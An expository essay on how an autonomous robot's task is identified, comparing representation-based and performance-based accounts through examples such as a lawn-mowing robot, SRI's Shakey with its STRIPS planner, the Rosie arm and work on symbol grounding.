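# How an Autonomous Robot's Task Is Identified: Internal Representation and Observable Performance

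## Designer, robot and observer: three views of a task

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them without a person steering it from moment to moment. People build such robots for jobs such as vacuuming a carpet or marking the mines in a minefield with colour. The designer may be absent while the robot is running, which raises the question of what makes the job the robot's. Researchers in robotics, cognitive science and philosophy have given two kinds of answer. On the *representation-based account*, a robot has identified its task when it holds an internal state that stands for the result to be achieved and uses that state to guide its actions. On the *performance-based account*, the robot's observable performance determines which task it has, regardless of what is inside the machine.

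Both accounts depend on saying clearly what a task is, which people often get wrong. In *Embodied Cognitive Science*, a chapter of their 1999 textbook on intelligence, Pfeifer and Scheier give the example of a robot for a soccer field. The designer says the robot's task is to "mow the lawn". The designer wants short grass but can't think of another way to get it, and so names the task after the method. Sheep would also keep the grass short, and a robot with a blunt blade can mow all day and leave the grass long.

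The *task* is the result that somebody wants, in this example short grass. *Behaviour* is what the robot does in its surroundings, as an observer would describe it, such as driving, turning at the edge and cutting. The *mechanism* is the body, sensors, wiring and program that help produce the behaviour. *Performance* is behaviour judged against a success criterion, for instance that no grass on the field is taller than five centimetres on Saturday morning.

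Pfeifer and Scheier insist that behaviour cannot be reduced to an internal mechanism, because it arises from the interaction between a robot and its environment. A mower running the same program will trace neat strips on a flat field and dig itself into the mud on a wet slope. They also concede that the difference between a task and a desired behaviour often matters little in practice, because a designer can use either one to specify what a robot should do. The difference matters when a robot performs the desired behaviour without accomplishing the task, as when a mower with a blunt blade does everything in its specification but leaves the grass long.

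### The frame-of-reference problem

Three parties can describe the mower. The designer had the task in mind, chose the sensors and wrote the program. An observer sees the robot from outside and describes it in whatever words come naturally. The robot's own viewpoint is a figure of speech for what its sensors register and what its internal states do with those readings. Pfeifer and Scheier illustrate this third viewpoint with the "Solitary Fungus Eater", an imaginary creature that the psychologist Masanao Toda proposed in 1961. The Fungus Eater works on a distant planet, collecting uranium ore and living on a local fungus. It is too far away for remote control, so all its information has to come through its own sensors, one for vision and one for ore. It has only detector readings to work with, even though people at home may think about the ore in tonnes.

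The *frame-of-reference problem* is the risk of confusing these viewpoints, especially of mistaking an observer's description for a part of the machine. Pfeifer and Scheier give the example of sitting in a cafeteria when a friend gets up to go to class. You might describe him as "avoiding a chair" and then "going toward the exit", but you could also describe him as "moving left leg forward". Because the way you divide his behaviour is largely arbitrary, it would be rash to conclude that he has an internal module for each segment. Similarly, a robot that follows a wall may contain no "wall-following module".

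In some robots, the observer's category clearly does not match the machine's parts. In *Integrated Systems Based on Behaviors*, Brooks describes work at the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory on systems built from simple units that each connect sensing to action. An observer can see planning in the complete system, although no unit is a planner.

Pfeifer and Scheier extend the point from behaviours to tasks. They argue that animals don't have tasks at all. When a biologist speaks of an animal's task of gathering food, the word sums up an effect the biologist has noticed, which is that food ends up in the nest if the animals behave in this way. Pfeifer and Scheier conclude that "There need be no internal representation of the task within the agent." On this view, we can't infer what a machine contains from what an observer sees, but some robots may still contain a representation of their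 task. This is a weaker claim than the performance-based account, which treats a robot's internals as irrelevant to identifying its task even when they include such a representation.

Clancey (1989), in *The Frame of Reference Problem in Cognitive Modeling*, restated the problem as questions that apply to any robot. Do the representations belong to the robot, the designer or the observer, and where is the knowledge? He found four answers in the research of his day.

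- **In the robot's memory.** In classical planning, programmers store descriptions of the world and of the robot's own behaviour as maps, constraints and strategies, and the program interprets them as instructions.
- **In the designer's specification.** Stanley Rosenschein wrote a formal description of how the states of a machine should relate to the states of its environment, and then derived a circuit from it. The description is the designer's working tool, and the circuit need not store it.
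- **In the relation between robot and surroundings.** Philip Agre gave his program internal terms, but terms tied to its current activity, along the lines of "the ice cube that the ice cube I just kicked will collide with". It had no need of an overall map.
- **In the eye of the observer.** Harold Cohen's program AARON drew people standing in a garden. Viewers saw depth in the pictures, while the program followed flat, two-dimensional rules such as finding enough space for the next figure.

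AARON is the most instructive of these because it represented some aspects of its task but not others. Cohen described each line as the product of matching the drawing's current state to a desired end state, so something in the program stood for a result. Yet the program kept no picture of the drawing as a whole, and nothing in it matched the depth that viewers saw. To ask whether a machine "has a goal inside", one therefore has to specify which goal, and whether it is the one that the designer or the observer has in mind.

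Clancey suggested that most existing models of problem-solving are better classed as an observer's descriptions than as mechanisms that cause the behaviour. He also argued that a designer's specification is itself a piece of language, and that its meaning shifts as the designer watches the machine and reinterprets what was written. For example, a designer who asks for short grass and gets bare earth will see that the request had a lower limit that nobody stated, and that perhaps nobody had thought of before seeing the damage. Clancey's analysis of how four groups built their programs shows that the meaning of the designer's statement of the task can change, even though that statement looks like the most fixed of the viewpoints. It can't show that no robot holds a representation of its task.

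Lanz and the ethologist David McFarland applied the same thinking to goals in *On representation, goals and cognition* (1995). They held that there are different kinds of purposive behaviour, which involve different notions of a goal, and that the goals look different to the agent, the designer and the "naive observer". A passer-by who sees the mower go back and forth under the only tree on a hot afternoon may conclude that it seeks shade. The designer would say that it is cutting the grass. Inside the robot there may be only a battery reading and a signal from the boundary wire.

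Lanz and McFarland also distinguished information from representation. Information exists in the world whether or not anything uses it, while a representation requires a system that accesses the information and uses it. The height of the grass, for example, is information, and it becomes a candidate for representation only when some part of the robot reads it and acts on the reading. Further conditions must be met for it to count as a representation.

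In an extract from his book *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs* on Oxford University Press's blog, McFarland remarks that one can ask a robot's designer about its task, but can never do this with an animal. The designer's word is good evidence about which task the designer intended, but weaker evidence about what the robot has come to do, and it weakens further as the robot learns. Pfeifer and Scheier treat autonomy as a relation between two parties: the less A knows about B's internal state, the less A can control B, and the more autonomous B is relative to A. A robot that learns builds up a history to which its designer has only partial access, so asking the designer works worst with the most autonomous robots.

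### Two senses of "identify"

The phrase "how a robot's task is identified" is ambiguous, and much of the disagreement comes from this ambiguity. It can mean that the robot selects one of the things it could bring about and works towards it (*singling out*), or that a person watches the robot and works out what it is trying to do (*recognition*).

A robot's internal representation of its task and an observer's recognition of that task can each occur without the other. A mower with a flat battery may sit in a shed with a target height in its memory, and no visitor would recognise its task. A visitor to the soccer field may correctly recognise that a robot is there to keep the grass short, even when the robot itself represents no task. In that case, the designer identified the task before the robot ran and built a machine whose behaviour suits it.

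The representation-based account explains what singles out a robot's task, and the performance-based account starts from how an observer recognises it. An engineer could accept both, the first as an account of what happens in the robot and the second as an account of how outsiders find out its task. The two conflict because defenders of the performance-based account also claim that once an observer has recognised the task from a sufficient record of performance, there is no further fact about which task the robot "really" has. Defenders of the representation-based account hold that there is such a fact, and that the record is evidence of it, as a fever is evidence of an infection.

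### McFarland's three grades

In *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs*, McFarland draws finer distinctions than the one between machines with an internal goal and machines without one. *Guilty Robots*, a short review of the book, sets out his definitions.

A *goal-achieving system* changes its behaviour, for instance by stopping, once it reaches a goal state. An electric kettle is an example. When the water boils, steam heats a metal strip, which bends and cuts the current. The kettle responds to the water boiling, but no part of it represented boiling water beforehand.

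A *goal-seeking system* is one whose structure moves it towards a goal, although it contains no representation of that goal. The spring-loaded arm that shuts a fire door is an example. The door closes from whatever angle you release it, but no part of the arm detects that the door is closed or represents a closed door.

In a *goal-directed system*, a representation of the goal guides the behaviour. The cruise control of a car shows the steps, which Gary Cziko takes from the mathematician Norbert Wiener's diagram of a feedback system in *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*. A speedometer converts the rotation of the wheels into an electrical signal. A second signal stands for the speed that the driver has chosen. A comparator subtracts the chosen speed from the actual one:

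error = actual speed − goal speed

If the driver has chosen 100 kilometres an hour and a hill has slowed the car to 94, the error is −6, and the system gives the engine more fuel until the error is zero. If the driver then chooses 80, the same parts produce different behaviour, because the goal is represented by a signal that the driver can change without altering the rest of the system.

These grades don't form a hierarchy. The cruise control doesn't stop when it reaches its goal, while a kettle with a temperature dial could be both goal-directed and goal-achieving. A designer could also build the mower in any of the three ways. A goal-seeking mower has no grass sensor and wanders at random with its blade spinning at a height of four centimetres. A goal-achieving mower has a feeler that switches off the motor when it no longer meets resistance. A goal-directed mower stores the number four,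 measures the grass and compares the two. On an easy field, all three may leave the same lawn, so that measuring the grass wouldn't show which mower had cut it.

McFarland's goal-seeking grade is broad enough to include a marble that spins in a bowl and comes to rest at the bottom. Bedau (1992) points out in *Goal-Directed Systems and the Good* that a woodpecker hunting for grubs has a goal but a pendulum returning to rest does not, though the pendulum dependably tends towards its resting point. (Bedau uses "goal-directed" more broadly than McFarland does, for anything that truly has a goal.) McFarland's goal-seeking grade includes the pendulum for the same reason it includes the marble. One can distinguish the door closer from both by adding that somebody made it to shut the door, but this distinction depends on a fact about the designer that neither the inside of the arm nor its motion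 would reveal.

McFarland himself doubted how much of nature belongs in the goal-directed grade. In *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals* (1989), a debate between three scientists and three philosophers to which he contributed the essay "The teleological imperative", he questioned whether the scientific study of animal behaviour needs the concept of goal-directed behaviour at all. The philosopher Alan Montefiore replied from the other extreme that nobody can explain the meaningful use of language without such concepts. McFarland's doubt about animals applies only partly to robots, because an engineer can install a goal representation and show where it is, while a biologist has to infer one from what an animal does.

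### What each account has to explain

In its strongest form, the representation-based account is a claim about what causes the robot's behaviour. The mower turns left because the grass there is taller than the height it stores. This explanation also provides a basis for predicting what the mower will do on a field it has never crossed, which a description of its past behaviour alone does not.

The performance-based account is supported by the fact that a task concerns the world. Short grass is a condition of the field, and the owner who pays for it has no reason to examine how the mower works inside. Two mowers with the same record over every kind of weather and terrain are equally good at keeping grass short. McFarland took a similar position in earlier work with Tom Bösser. According to the publisher's summary of *Intelligent behavior in animals and robots* (McFarland and Bösser, 1993),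 the outcome of behaviour defines it as intelligent, regardless of the mechanism that produces it. Extending this thesis from intelligence to tasks takes a further step, but the reasoning applies well enough.

Their main example was a household robot that washes and puts away dishes and cleans floors and windows. In *Tin men in pinnies* (1995), a review of the book for Times Higher Education, the Edinburgh roboticist Benedict St Johnston explained that the robot would have many simple skills and an internal system of values for weighing the advantages and disadvantages of using one skill over another, rather than a single high-level goal of a clean house. He objected that the book offered no behaviour from a real robot to support its theory, and he doubted that a machine of the time could tell a dirty plate from a clean one. In this design, the robot contains something like preferences, but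 none of them need represent the result that the owner wants.

Success, failure and a change of task put pressure on the two accounts in different places.

Suppose a drought stops the grass growing while the robot mower stands broken in its shed, so the field meets the criterion for success. On the representation-based account, the robot has achieved nothing, because its stored target did not guide any behaviour that led to the result. A defender of the performance-based account can agree, but only by requiring that the robot's behaviour caused the result, which checking the field alone cannot establish. Robots that reliably do the job without any task representation are harder for the representation-based account to explain. Its defenders must either find a representation in such a robot or say that it has no task of its own.

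Barandiaran and Rama point out in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness* that describing a system by its goals presupposes that it could fail to reach them. The representation-based account can explain failure as a mismatch between the stored target and the result, such as a target of four centimetres when the grass is nine centimetres high. This explanation doesn't work when the target itself is wrong. If the designer types 40 instead of 4, the robot matches its representation perfectly while the grass grows knee-high. One then has to say that the robot singled out a different task from the designer's.

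Failure is a more serious problem for the performance-based account. If a robot's task is whatever its behaviour achieves, no robot ever fails. The criterion for success has to come from something other than the performance being judged, which could be the robot's record on better days or what the designer or owner wants. Relying on the designer brings back a viewpoint the account was meant to avoid. Relying on the record leaves the observer to choose a label for the task, and the forum post *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* warns against trusting such labels. It describes a robot that shoots at blue objects, and argues that calling it a "blue-minimizing robot" is already a mistake, because it minimises nothing and merely runs its program. An owner who wants blue objects gone could still use the label as a success criterion, but the label would then describe the owner's task, and it is disputed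 whether that is also the robot's task.

**A change of task.** At noon the owner resets the target from four centimetres to six. On the representation-based account, the robot's task changed at noon. If the whole field stands at three centimetres, an observer will see no difference for days, until the robot drives past a five-centimetre patch that it would have cut before. A defender of the performance-based account can reply that performance includes what the robot *would* do with such a patch. That is fair, but an observer can find this out only by testing the robot patch by patch.

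The opposite problem arises when behaviour changes but the task stays the same. Pfeifer and Scheier describe a robot that collects soda cans and must stop from time to time to recharge. An observer who saw only the hour at the charging station might conclude that the robot was no longer collecting cans. To avoid that conclusion, the observer has to watch for longer, and Pfeifer and Scheier's discussion of self-sufficiency suggests a full cycle of day and night. The hour at the charger was part of keeping the place clean if, by the end of the cycle, the robot has cleared the cans that piled up, but it was the start of a failure if the robot stays there so long that it can never catch up.

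## Tasks written into the robot as explicit goals

The most direct way to give a robot a task is to store a description of the desired result and let a program work out how to achieve it. The mower's stored number is such a description, though a number can describe only one quantity. The robot Shakey stored its goals as sentences in a logical language, so its designers could set any result the language could express.

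A team at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) developed Shakey between 1966 and 1972. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) collects the project's technical reports. Shakey was a wheeled vehicle with a television camera, an optical range-finder and whisker-like touch sensors, and a large computer controlled it by radio. The centre of its software was a *world model*, a store of sentences about rooms, doors, boxes and the robot itself. A planner called STRIPS used this model to find a sequence of actions that would lead to the goal, and *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) describes the planner in detail. Another program, PLANEX, carried out the plan and monitored the results.

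### Fetching a box

In Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, the worked example is to fetch a box from the next room. The robot is in room R1 and the box, BOX1, is in room R2. Door D1 joins R1 to R2, and door D2 joins R2 to a further room, R3. The initial model contains these sentences:

- INROOM(ROBOT, R1)
- INROOM(BOX1, R2)
- BOX(BOX1)
- CONNECTS(D1, R1, R2)
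- CONNECTS(D2, R2, R3)

It also has a rule that every door works in both directions. The goal is one more sentence:

∃x [BOX(x) ∧ INROOM(x, R1)]

In English, the goal is "There is a box in room R1." This describes a result and leaves open which box to use and how to get it there.

To plan, STRIPS needs a description of each action, called an *operator*. An operator consists of a precondition, a list of sentences to delete from the model and a list of sentences to add. It is separate from the routine that turns the wheels.

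| | GOTHRU(d, r1, r2): the robot goes through door d from room r1 to room r2 | PUSHTHRU(b, d, r1, r2): the robot pushes object b through door d from room r1 to room r2 |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | The robot is in r1, and d connects r1 to r2 | The robot and b are in r1, and d connects r1 to r2 |
| Delete | The robot's old location | The old locations of the robot and b |
| Add | INROOM(ROBOT, r2) | INROOM(ROBOT, r2), INROOM(b, r2) |

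STRIPS assumes that everything an operator doesn't list stays the same. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) explained in their technical note *STRIPS* that they made this assumption to avoid a difficulty in an earlier system by Green. In that system, the programmer had to add axioms for whatever an action left unchanged, for instance that boxes stay where they are when the robot drives off. Researchers call this difficulty the *frame problem*, which is unrelated to the frame-of-reference problem.

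The search works backwards from the goal:

1. STRIPS tries to prove the goal from the initial model. The proof fails, but it could continue if the model contained INROOM(BOX1, R1).
2. PUSHTHRU can add that sentence. Its precondition becomes a subgoal: the robot and BOX1 must be in the same room, with a door from there to R1.
3. BOX1 is in R2, and D1 leads from R2 to R1, so the only missing sentence is INROOM(ROBOT, R2). GOTHRU can add it, and the precondition of GOTHRU already holds.
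4. STRIPS applies GOTHRU(D1, R1, R2) to the model. In the new model the robot is in R2, and the precondition for pushing is provable.
5. STRIPS applies PUSHTHRU(BOX1, D1, R2, R1). The robot and the box are now both in R1, the goal is provable and the search ends.

The result is a two-step plan, which the computer produces by manipulating sentences before the robot moves. The first step sends the robot out of the room where the box has to go, because leaving helps make the goal sentence true. In McFarland's terms, Shakey is goal-directed because it uses a stored description of the intended result to select its actions.

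### Execution and the completion check

PLANEX doesn't simply run through the steps. Before each action it searches the plan from the end backwards for the latest point at which the robot could pick it up. For the box task, this amounts to a short list of conditions that PLANEX checks from top to bottom:

| Provable from the current model | What PLANEX does |
|---|---|
| BOX1 is a box and is in R1 | Stops |
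| The robot and BOX1 are in the same room, which has a door to R1 | Pushes BOX1 through that door |
| BOX1 is in a room with a door to R1, and the robot is in a room next to BOX1's | Drives the robot to BOX1's room |
| None of these | Calls STRIPS for a new plan |

If all goes well, the robot drives to R2, pushes BOX1 into R1 and stops. If the box slips off the push bar and the robot arrives in R1 alone, PLANEX sends the robot back to R2, provided the model registers what happened. If someone carries the box into R1 while the robot is on its way, PLANEX stops without pushing anything. If someone carries it to R3, which has no door to R1, none of the conditions holds and STRIPS has to plan a longer route.

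The completion check is narrower than the goal. Any box in R1 makes the goal sentence true, but the check requires BOX1 because STRIPS used that box in its proof. If a colleague put a different box in R1, the robot would carry on fetching BOX1. Fikes and colleagues knew that a more general check was possible but left it out to avoid complication. Even with an explicit goal, the robot therefore had two descriptions of the result, one for planning and one for deciding when to stop, and a situation could satisfy the first but not the second.

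### New obstacles and new tasks

Fikes and colleagues tested the system in an environment of seven rooms and eight doors, which took about 160 sentences to model. In one experiment, the robot had to cross a second room to reach a third, but found a box blocking the door between those two rooms. PLANEX filled in the same general plan differently and sent the robot through a fourth room, whereas a fixed list of movements would have failed at the blocked door.

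A new task required only a new goal sentence. Fikes and colleagues gave STRIPS five tasks in a row with the same operators and let it save each plan in a general form for later use. The fourth task, pushing three boxes together, took about 14 minutes of computing without the saved plans and under five with them. The fifth needed eleven steps, and STRIPS couldn't solve it without the saved plans. These results are more about planning than acting, since the fifth plan included opening a door and Shakey had no routine for that.

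This separation of the goal from the skills needed to reach it was influential. Fikes and Nilsson later noted in a retrospective that, for many years, research on automatic planning had often built on the STRIPS representation.

### Goals taught by a person

Shakey's users had to write their goals in logic. In *Learning task goals interactively with visual demonstrations*, Kirk, Mininger and Laird (2016) removed that requirement with Rosie, a robot arm over a table of foam blocks. A teacher can describe a goal to Rosie in simple English, set up an example of the finished state, or give step-by-step instructions and say when the task is done. In each case, Rosie stores the goal as a set of objects and relations.

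The example demonstration uses the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of blocks from one place to another. The teacher puts the finished stack on the blue location without solving the puzzle. Rosie compares this state with the initial one and keeps the change, that the large block is now on the blue location. It then adds other facts about that block and that location. The small block was on the medium one and the medium block was on the large one both before and after the move, so neither relation enters the goal. Without a correction, a large block alone on the blue location would count as a finished tower.

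Rosie reports its hypothesis in English, beginning "I think the goal is that...". The teacher can then see the gap and give the instruction to attend to the blocks, along with instructions to ignore two superfluous relations. The next report contains the whole stack. A teacher who could only watch the arm would have to wait for a wrong move to discover the mistake, and might misread it. (Other robots have to infer a goal from what a person does, without a teacher who sets out to show it.)

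When the teacher gives step-by-step instructions, Rosie infers the goal from the effects of its actions that still hold at the end. To store a red block, it opens the pantry, picks up the block, puts it inside and closes the door. By then the block is no longer in the gripper and the pantry is no longer open, so the goal is that the block is in the pantry and the pantry is closed. Rosie replaces "the red block" with a variable so that the same goal applies to other objects.

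Kirk and colleagues explain that a goal extracted from a working procedure is useful when the procedure no longer fits the situation. For example, if Rosie has learned to move blocks to open locations and then has to move one to the closed pantry, it can use the goal to search for the extra step of opening the door.

Kirk and colleagues report that Rosie learned correct goals for four games and five household-style tasks, but they assumed perfect instruction in the household tests. Rosie also can't learn tasks without a final state, such as patrolling a building. Keeping the grass short all summer is another such task, because a mower that stopped for good once the grass was short would fail.

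### Purposes and desires

The goal ∃x [BOX(x) ∧ INROOM(x, R1)] is useless in a building without a room R1. A robot that works in many places needs a description of the desired result that doesn't depend on the place. *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro et al., 2024) proposes a framework for such descriptions. It addresses robots that explore and learn skills without an assigned task, and that may waste time on anything unexpected or search through somebody's bag.

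A *purpose* is what a designer or user wants from the robot, so it is close to what this report has called a task. A *desire* is the robot's internal representation of a purpose. It must not depend on the domain, which is the particular environment together with the robot's sensors and body. A desire is a *need* if the designer hardwires it and a *mission* if the robot learns it. In each domain, the desire corresponds to a *robot-goal*, which is the set of observations that would satisfy it. Through these observations, it also corresponds to a *state-goal*, which is a set of states of the world. For example, the purpose of sorting fruit into different containers might mean bananas in a basket and pineapples in a case in one kitchen, and apples in a pot and pears on a plate in another.

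Baldassarre and colleagues say when a desire matches a purpose. For a state s of the world, let u(s) be how the user represents it and r(s) how the robot represents it, each through their own senses. Let P be the set of representations that count as fulfilling the user's purpose, and D the set that count as fulfilling the robot's desire. If we leave out noise in the senses, the two match when, in every domain,

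{s : u(s) is in P} = {s : r(s) is in D}

Baldassarre and colleagues call this *triangular alignment*, because purpose and desire refer to the same states of the world. The user and the robot can represent those states quite differently. Alignment can be partial, and a robot whose set of states overlaps well with the user's may still be useful.

The match can fail in several places. A robot that learns its mission from examples may generalise from them wrongly. Baldassarre and colleagues point out that even if the purpose is shared in natural language, so that user and robot store the same sentence, the two may connect its words to different things. Even a well-chosen desire has to be *grounded*: the robot must recognise fruit and containers in a kitchen it has never seen and work out an arrangement that would satisfy the desire. Finally, a robot has several desires at once and must arbitrate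 between them, so if it gives too much weight to its battery, it may rarely act on its mission even when the mission is right.

An imagined robot illustrates the framework. It has a need for energy, a need for smiling people and a mission from its user, "visit human during day time". The robot also visits people at night, because the mission doesn't penalise night visits. The user then adds a prohibition on night visits with a utility of −10. Similarly, a reward of +1 for recharging at night doesn't penalise recharging by day, so the user may need another prohibition to prevent daytime recharging.

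It is hard to say whether the robot was misaligned before the user added the prohibition. If the purpose is what the user stated, the mission matched it and the night visits were not errors. If the purpose is what the user wanted, the mission was wrong from the start, but there was no record of that purpose to compare it with. Triangular alignment can detect errors in copying a stated purpose, but not omissions from the user's statement.

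### Where explicit goals break down

People usually state tasks informally. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* gives the example "deliver parcels promptly when they arrive" in its section *Tasks*. Before a robot can use this as a goal, the designer has to determine what counts as a solution, including how late a delivery can be and still be prompt. The planner determines whatever the designer doesn't specify.

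Nilsson and Fikes unintentionally gave a good example in a 1970 note, where they worked through a problem on paper before the program was finished. Object B is at place b, object C is at place c, and the goal is for B to be at k and C not to be at c. In the resulting plan, the robot pushes C to b, where B still is, and then pushes B to k. The first push is convenient because it also brings the robot to B. The model had a rule that one object can't be in two places, but no rule that two objects can't be in the same place. A person clearing a floor would take the second rule for granted, and on a real floor C would run into B.

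An omission like this is easy to repair once somebody notices it, but the completion check cannot reveal it because the check uses the same incomplete description. In Rosie's cooking task, the steak becomes cooked after five seconds on the hot stove. Kirk and colleagues found that "cooked" drops out of the goal unless the teacher says to wait for it or adds it afterwards, because no action of the robot directly causes it. The remaining goal is a steak on a stove that is switched off, so a raw steak on a cold stove would pass the check. Too much detail in the goal can also cause problems. If Rosie first learns to move a block that is in the closed pantry, an open pantry becomes part of the goal, and Rosie will open the pantry every time it moves anything.

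The completion check can also fail when the goal is right, because PLANEX proves the goal from the model, and the model can be wrong about the room. Fikes and colleagues warned that actions may not do what the designer intended and that sensor data may be inaccurate. If a routine records a successful push when the box has slipped off the bar, the goal becomes provable and the robot stops with the box still in R2. The robot could also keep looking for a box it has already delivered.

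The SRI team reduced such errors by simplifying the surroundings. According to Nilsson, they used plain red, grey or white blocks and wedges, chose a floor without visible markings and kept the lighting almost free of shadows. They first used black paint but changed to red because the range-finder needed more reflected light. Rosie's designers went further and simulated the pantry door and the cooking, so the robot could not misperceive either. The success of completion checks in these projects is therefore weak evidence of how well such checks would work in an ordinary kitchen.

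Fikes and colleagues also considered an action that consistently fails to have its predicted effect. One could correct the prediction, restrict the action to conditions in which it works, or rewrite the routine, but they had no algorithm for any of these. They remarked that the problem arises only with real robots, because a simulated action always does what its description predicts.

Someone watching a robot stop without the box cannot tell whether it had the wrong goal or a wrong belief about where the box was. An engineer can tell by reading the goal sentence and the world model. This is an advantage of the representation-based account for robots like Shakey, but it depends on the assumption that INROOM(BOX1, R1) is about a box and a room for the robot, and not only for the people who wrote it.

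## When an internal state counts as the robot's representation of its task

The representation-based account works only if the sentence INROOM(BOX1, R1) meant something to Shakey as well as to its programmers. Philosophers and roboticists have proposed several conditions that an internal state must meet to represent anything for the robot.

### A wire that tracks an edge

The weakest condition is *covariation*, under which a state represents whatever it reliably varies with. Suppose a light sensor above a table has an output wire whose voltage rises steadily as the edge of a box moves from left to right. Anyone with a voltmeter could work out the edge's position from the voltage. The voltage would meet the condition even if the wire were connected to nothing else and so had no effect on the robot's behavior.

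The voltage also varies with the amount of light that reaches the sensor and, if all the boxes are the same width, with the position of the opposite edge. Covariation gives no reason to pick one of these as what the voltage represents.

The philosopher William Ramsey turned this kind of worry into a general test, the *job description challenge*, which is to say what a state does inside a system that makes it a representation. *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (Ward, 2026) sets out and extends the test. Ramsey argued that reliable detection isn't enough. The immune system reacts reliably to infections, but nobody thinks its job is to represent them, and he classed such detectors as mere relay switches. Some philosophers think he went too far. Rupert, for instance, counts detectors as representations when they are part of a cognitive system. The loose wire still wouldn't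 qualify, because it isn't part of any system.

### Use

In *On representation, goals and cognition*, Lanz and McFarland require a representation to have a user, which rules out the loose wire. If an engineer connects the wire to a motor so that a gripper follows the edge, the signal has a user. But a relay switch also has a user in this sense, as does the feeler that switches off the goal-achieving mower when the grass no longer resists it, so the requirement has to specify what kind of use counts.

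Ward explains when *directive* states count as representations. These states shape what a system does, whereas descriptive states carry information about the world. A task representation is directive because it stands for a result that the robot is to bring about. Ward begins with directive states that plainly represent nothing, which she calls *triggers*. For example, the heart's contractions distribute oxygen around the body, but it would be odd to call them a command to the blood. A trigger reliably produces one behaviour, and once we know the cause and the effect, attributing content to the trigger explains nothing more.

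Content becomes useful when one state can bring about the same outcome through different behaviours. A honeybee's dance directs other bees to a particular place, and they have to fly differently to reach it in different winds. The dance's content explains why the destination stays the same while the flight changes. Ward also requires the state's contribution to be *specific*, roughly meaning that small changes in the state produce small changes in the outcome.

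A STRIPS goal sentence meets both requirements. The same sentence leads Shakey to drive in one situation and push in another, and changing R1 to R3 in the sentence sends the box to a different room. The feeler in the goal-achieving mower can only switch off the motor, so its signal is a trigger rather than a representation of the task.

Ward acknowledges that her account faces a difficulty because one can divide behaviour as finely as one likes. If beating 80 times a minute and 90 times a minute are two behaviours, the heart has two ways of distributing oxygen and starts to look like a representation after all. She sketches two replies. The explanatory context could determine which differences matter, or two behaviours could count as different only if the system that uses the state treats them differently. She concedes that the first reply makes representation relative to a context and that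 the second may be circular.

This matters for the cruise control, which uses its stored speed to keep the car at 100 kilometres an hour, supplying more fuel on a hill and less on the flat. Those could be two behaviours or two amounts of one. Ward denies that the arms of the Watt governor, an early speed regulator for steam engines, represent the valve opening they produce, because they can produce it only through one chain of mechanical parts. If the context decides such cases, the representation-based account loses some of its appeal, since it was meant to identify a fact about the robot that doesn't depend on who is describing it. This is less of a problem for Shakey, because driving to another room and pushing a box are different behaviours on any sensible count.

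### Grounding

A state can guide behaviour flexibly without determining what it represents. STRIPS would find the same plan if its programmers replaced INROOM with Q2 and BOX1 with Q7 throughout. They could even use the same sentences to model parcels and depots, because nothing in the sentences themselves makes them about boxes and rooms.

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the *symbol grounding problem*, the question of how symbols can have meaning within a system, independently of the people who interpret them. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, retell his thought experiment, in which a system that knows no language has to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. The system can look up any string of characters, but it finds only more strings and never connects them to the things they name. *Not Cheating on the Turing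 Test* (2022) makes the same point with an ordinary book, whose symbols have no meaning for the book itself.

An engineer will object that Shakey was more than a dictionary, since its camera could add sentences about boxes to the model and its wheels took it to the boxes. Harnad thought the problem solvable and proposed combining symbols with neural networks. But according to *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), he argued in 2024 that training a system on images as well as text merely replaces the Chinese-Chinese dictionary with a Chinese-image dictionary, because the images are also statistically encoded data.

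Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that a body and extra senses don't guarantee grounding, but they argue that grounding doesn't require them either. On their view, an internal state is about something in the world because of its causal history with that thing. They argue that even some language models trained only on text have the right kind of history, particularly those adjusted using human feedback. If this view is applied to robots, a robot's history matters more than its equipment. Real boxes influenced Shakey's programmers, who chose the symbol BOX1 and the routines connected to it. It is debatable whether a causal history that passes through the programmers is enough to ground the symbol.

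Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, presents a dilemma for anyone who thinks that the mind is a digital computer. If the mind computes over meaningful symbols, grounding hasn't explained their meaning, which was there from the start. If it computes over meaningless symbols, it doesn't yet have the thoughts or intentions it would need to give them meaning. A roboticist can reply that the robot needn't intend anything, because a designer or a training process can connect a state to boxes. But the wire is also causally connected to the edge of the box, so this reply works only if something distinguishes the state's connection from the wire's.

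Some roboticists reject the question. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015), a survey, calls the grounding problem ill-posed because it arises when engineers design a system of symbols first and then try to attach it to the world. The survey proposes letting symbols emerge instead. This would avoid the artificial gap between BOX1 and a box, but a person who wants the box in R1 would then have to find out which of the robot's own categories, if any, corresponds to "box".

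### Error

A representation has to be capable of being wrong. Bickhard argues in *Robots and Representations* that theories based on correspondence have trouble allowing for this, because a state that corresponds to the world is correct, and one that doesn't is not a representation at all. When a shadow raises the voltage in the wire, for example, one can say that the wire misrepresents the shadow as an edge, or that it has tracked both edges and shadows all along.

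Bickhard goes further and requires that the system itself be able to detect the error. A designer can find a false sentence in Shakey's model by comparing the model with the room. For the sentence to be false for the robot as well as for the designer, something in the robot must register that things haven't turned out as indicated.

He describes a simple way to build this, using a robot with a grasping routine and a pressure pad in its gripper. One pointer in the robot's memory picks out the routine. Another picks out a location that should contain a 1 when the routine ends, and will if the pad has registered pressure. Together the pointers indicate that grasping here will lead to that internal state. If the robot runs the routine and finds a 0, the indication was false, and the robot can use the mismatch to choose another action or to learn.

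Bickhard specifies that the pointers indicate an *internal* state. If they had to represent an object in the gripper, he would be explaining representation by assuming it. The pointers describe the surroundings only by implication, as having whatever properties will produce the 1.

This seems too thin to represent a box, since a chair leg would also press the pad. Bickhard answers that an object corresponds to a web of indications. A child can look at a toy block, drop it, chew it or put it away, and each of these leaves the others available, though sometimes only after an intermediate step such as turning the block over. A robot with such a web could mistake a chair leg for a box and discover the mistake when it tried to push it. It might still never discover some mistakes, but Bickhard requires only that the system be able to detect error.

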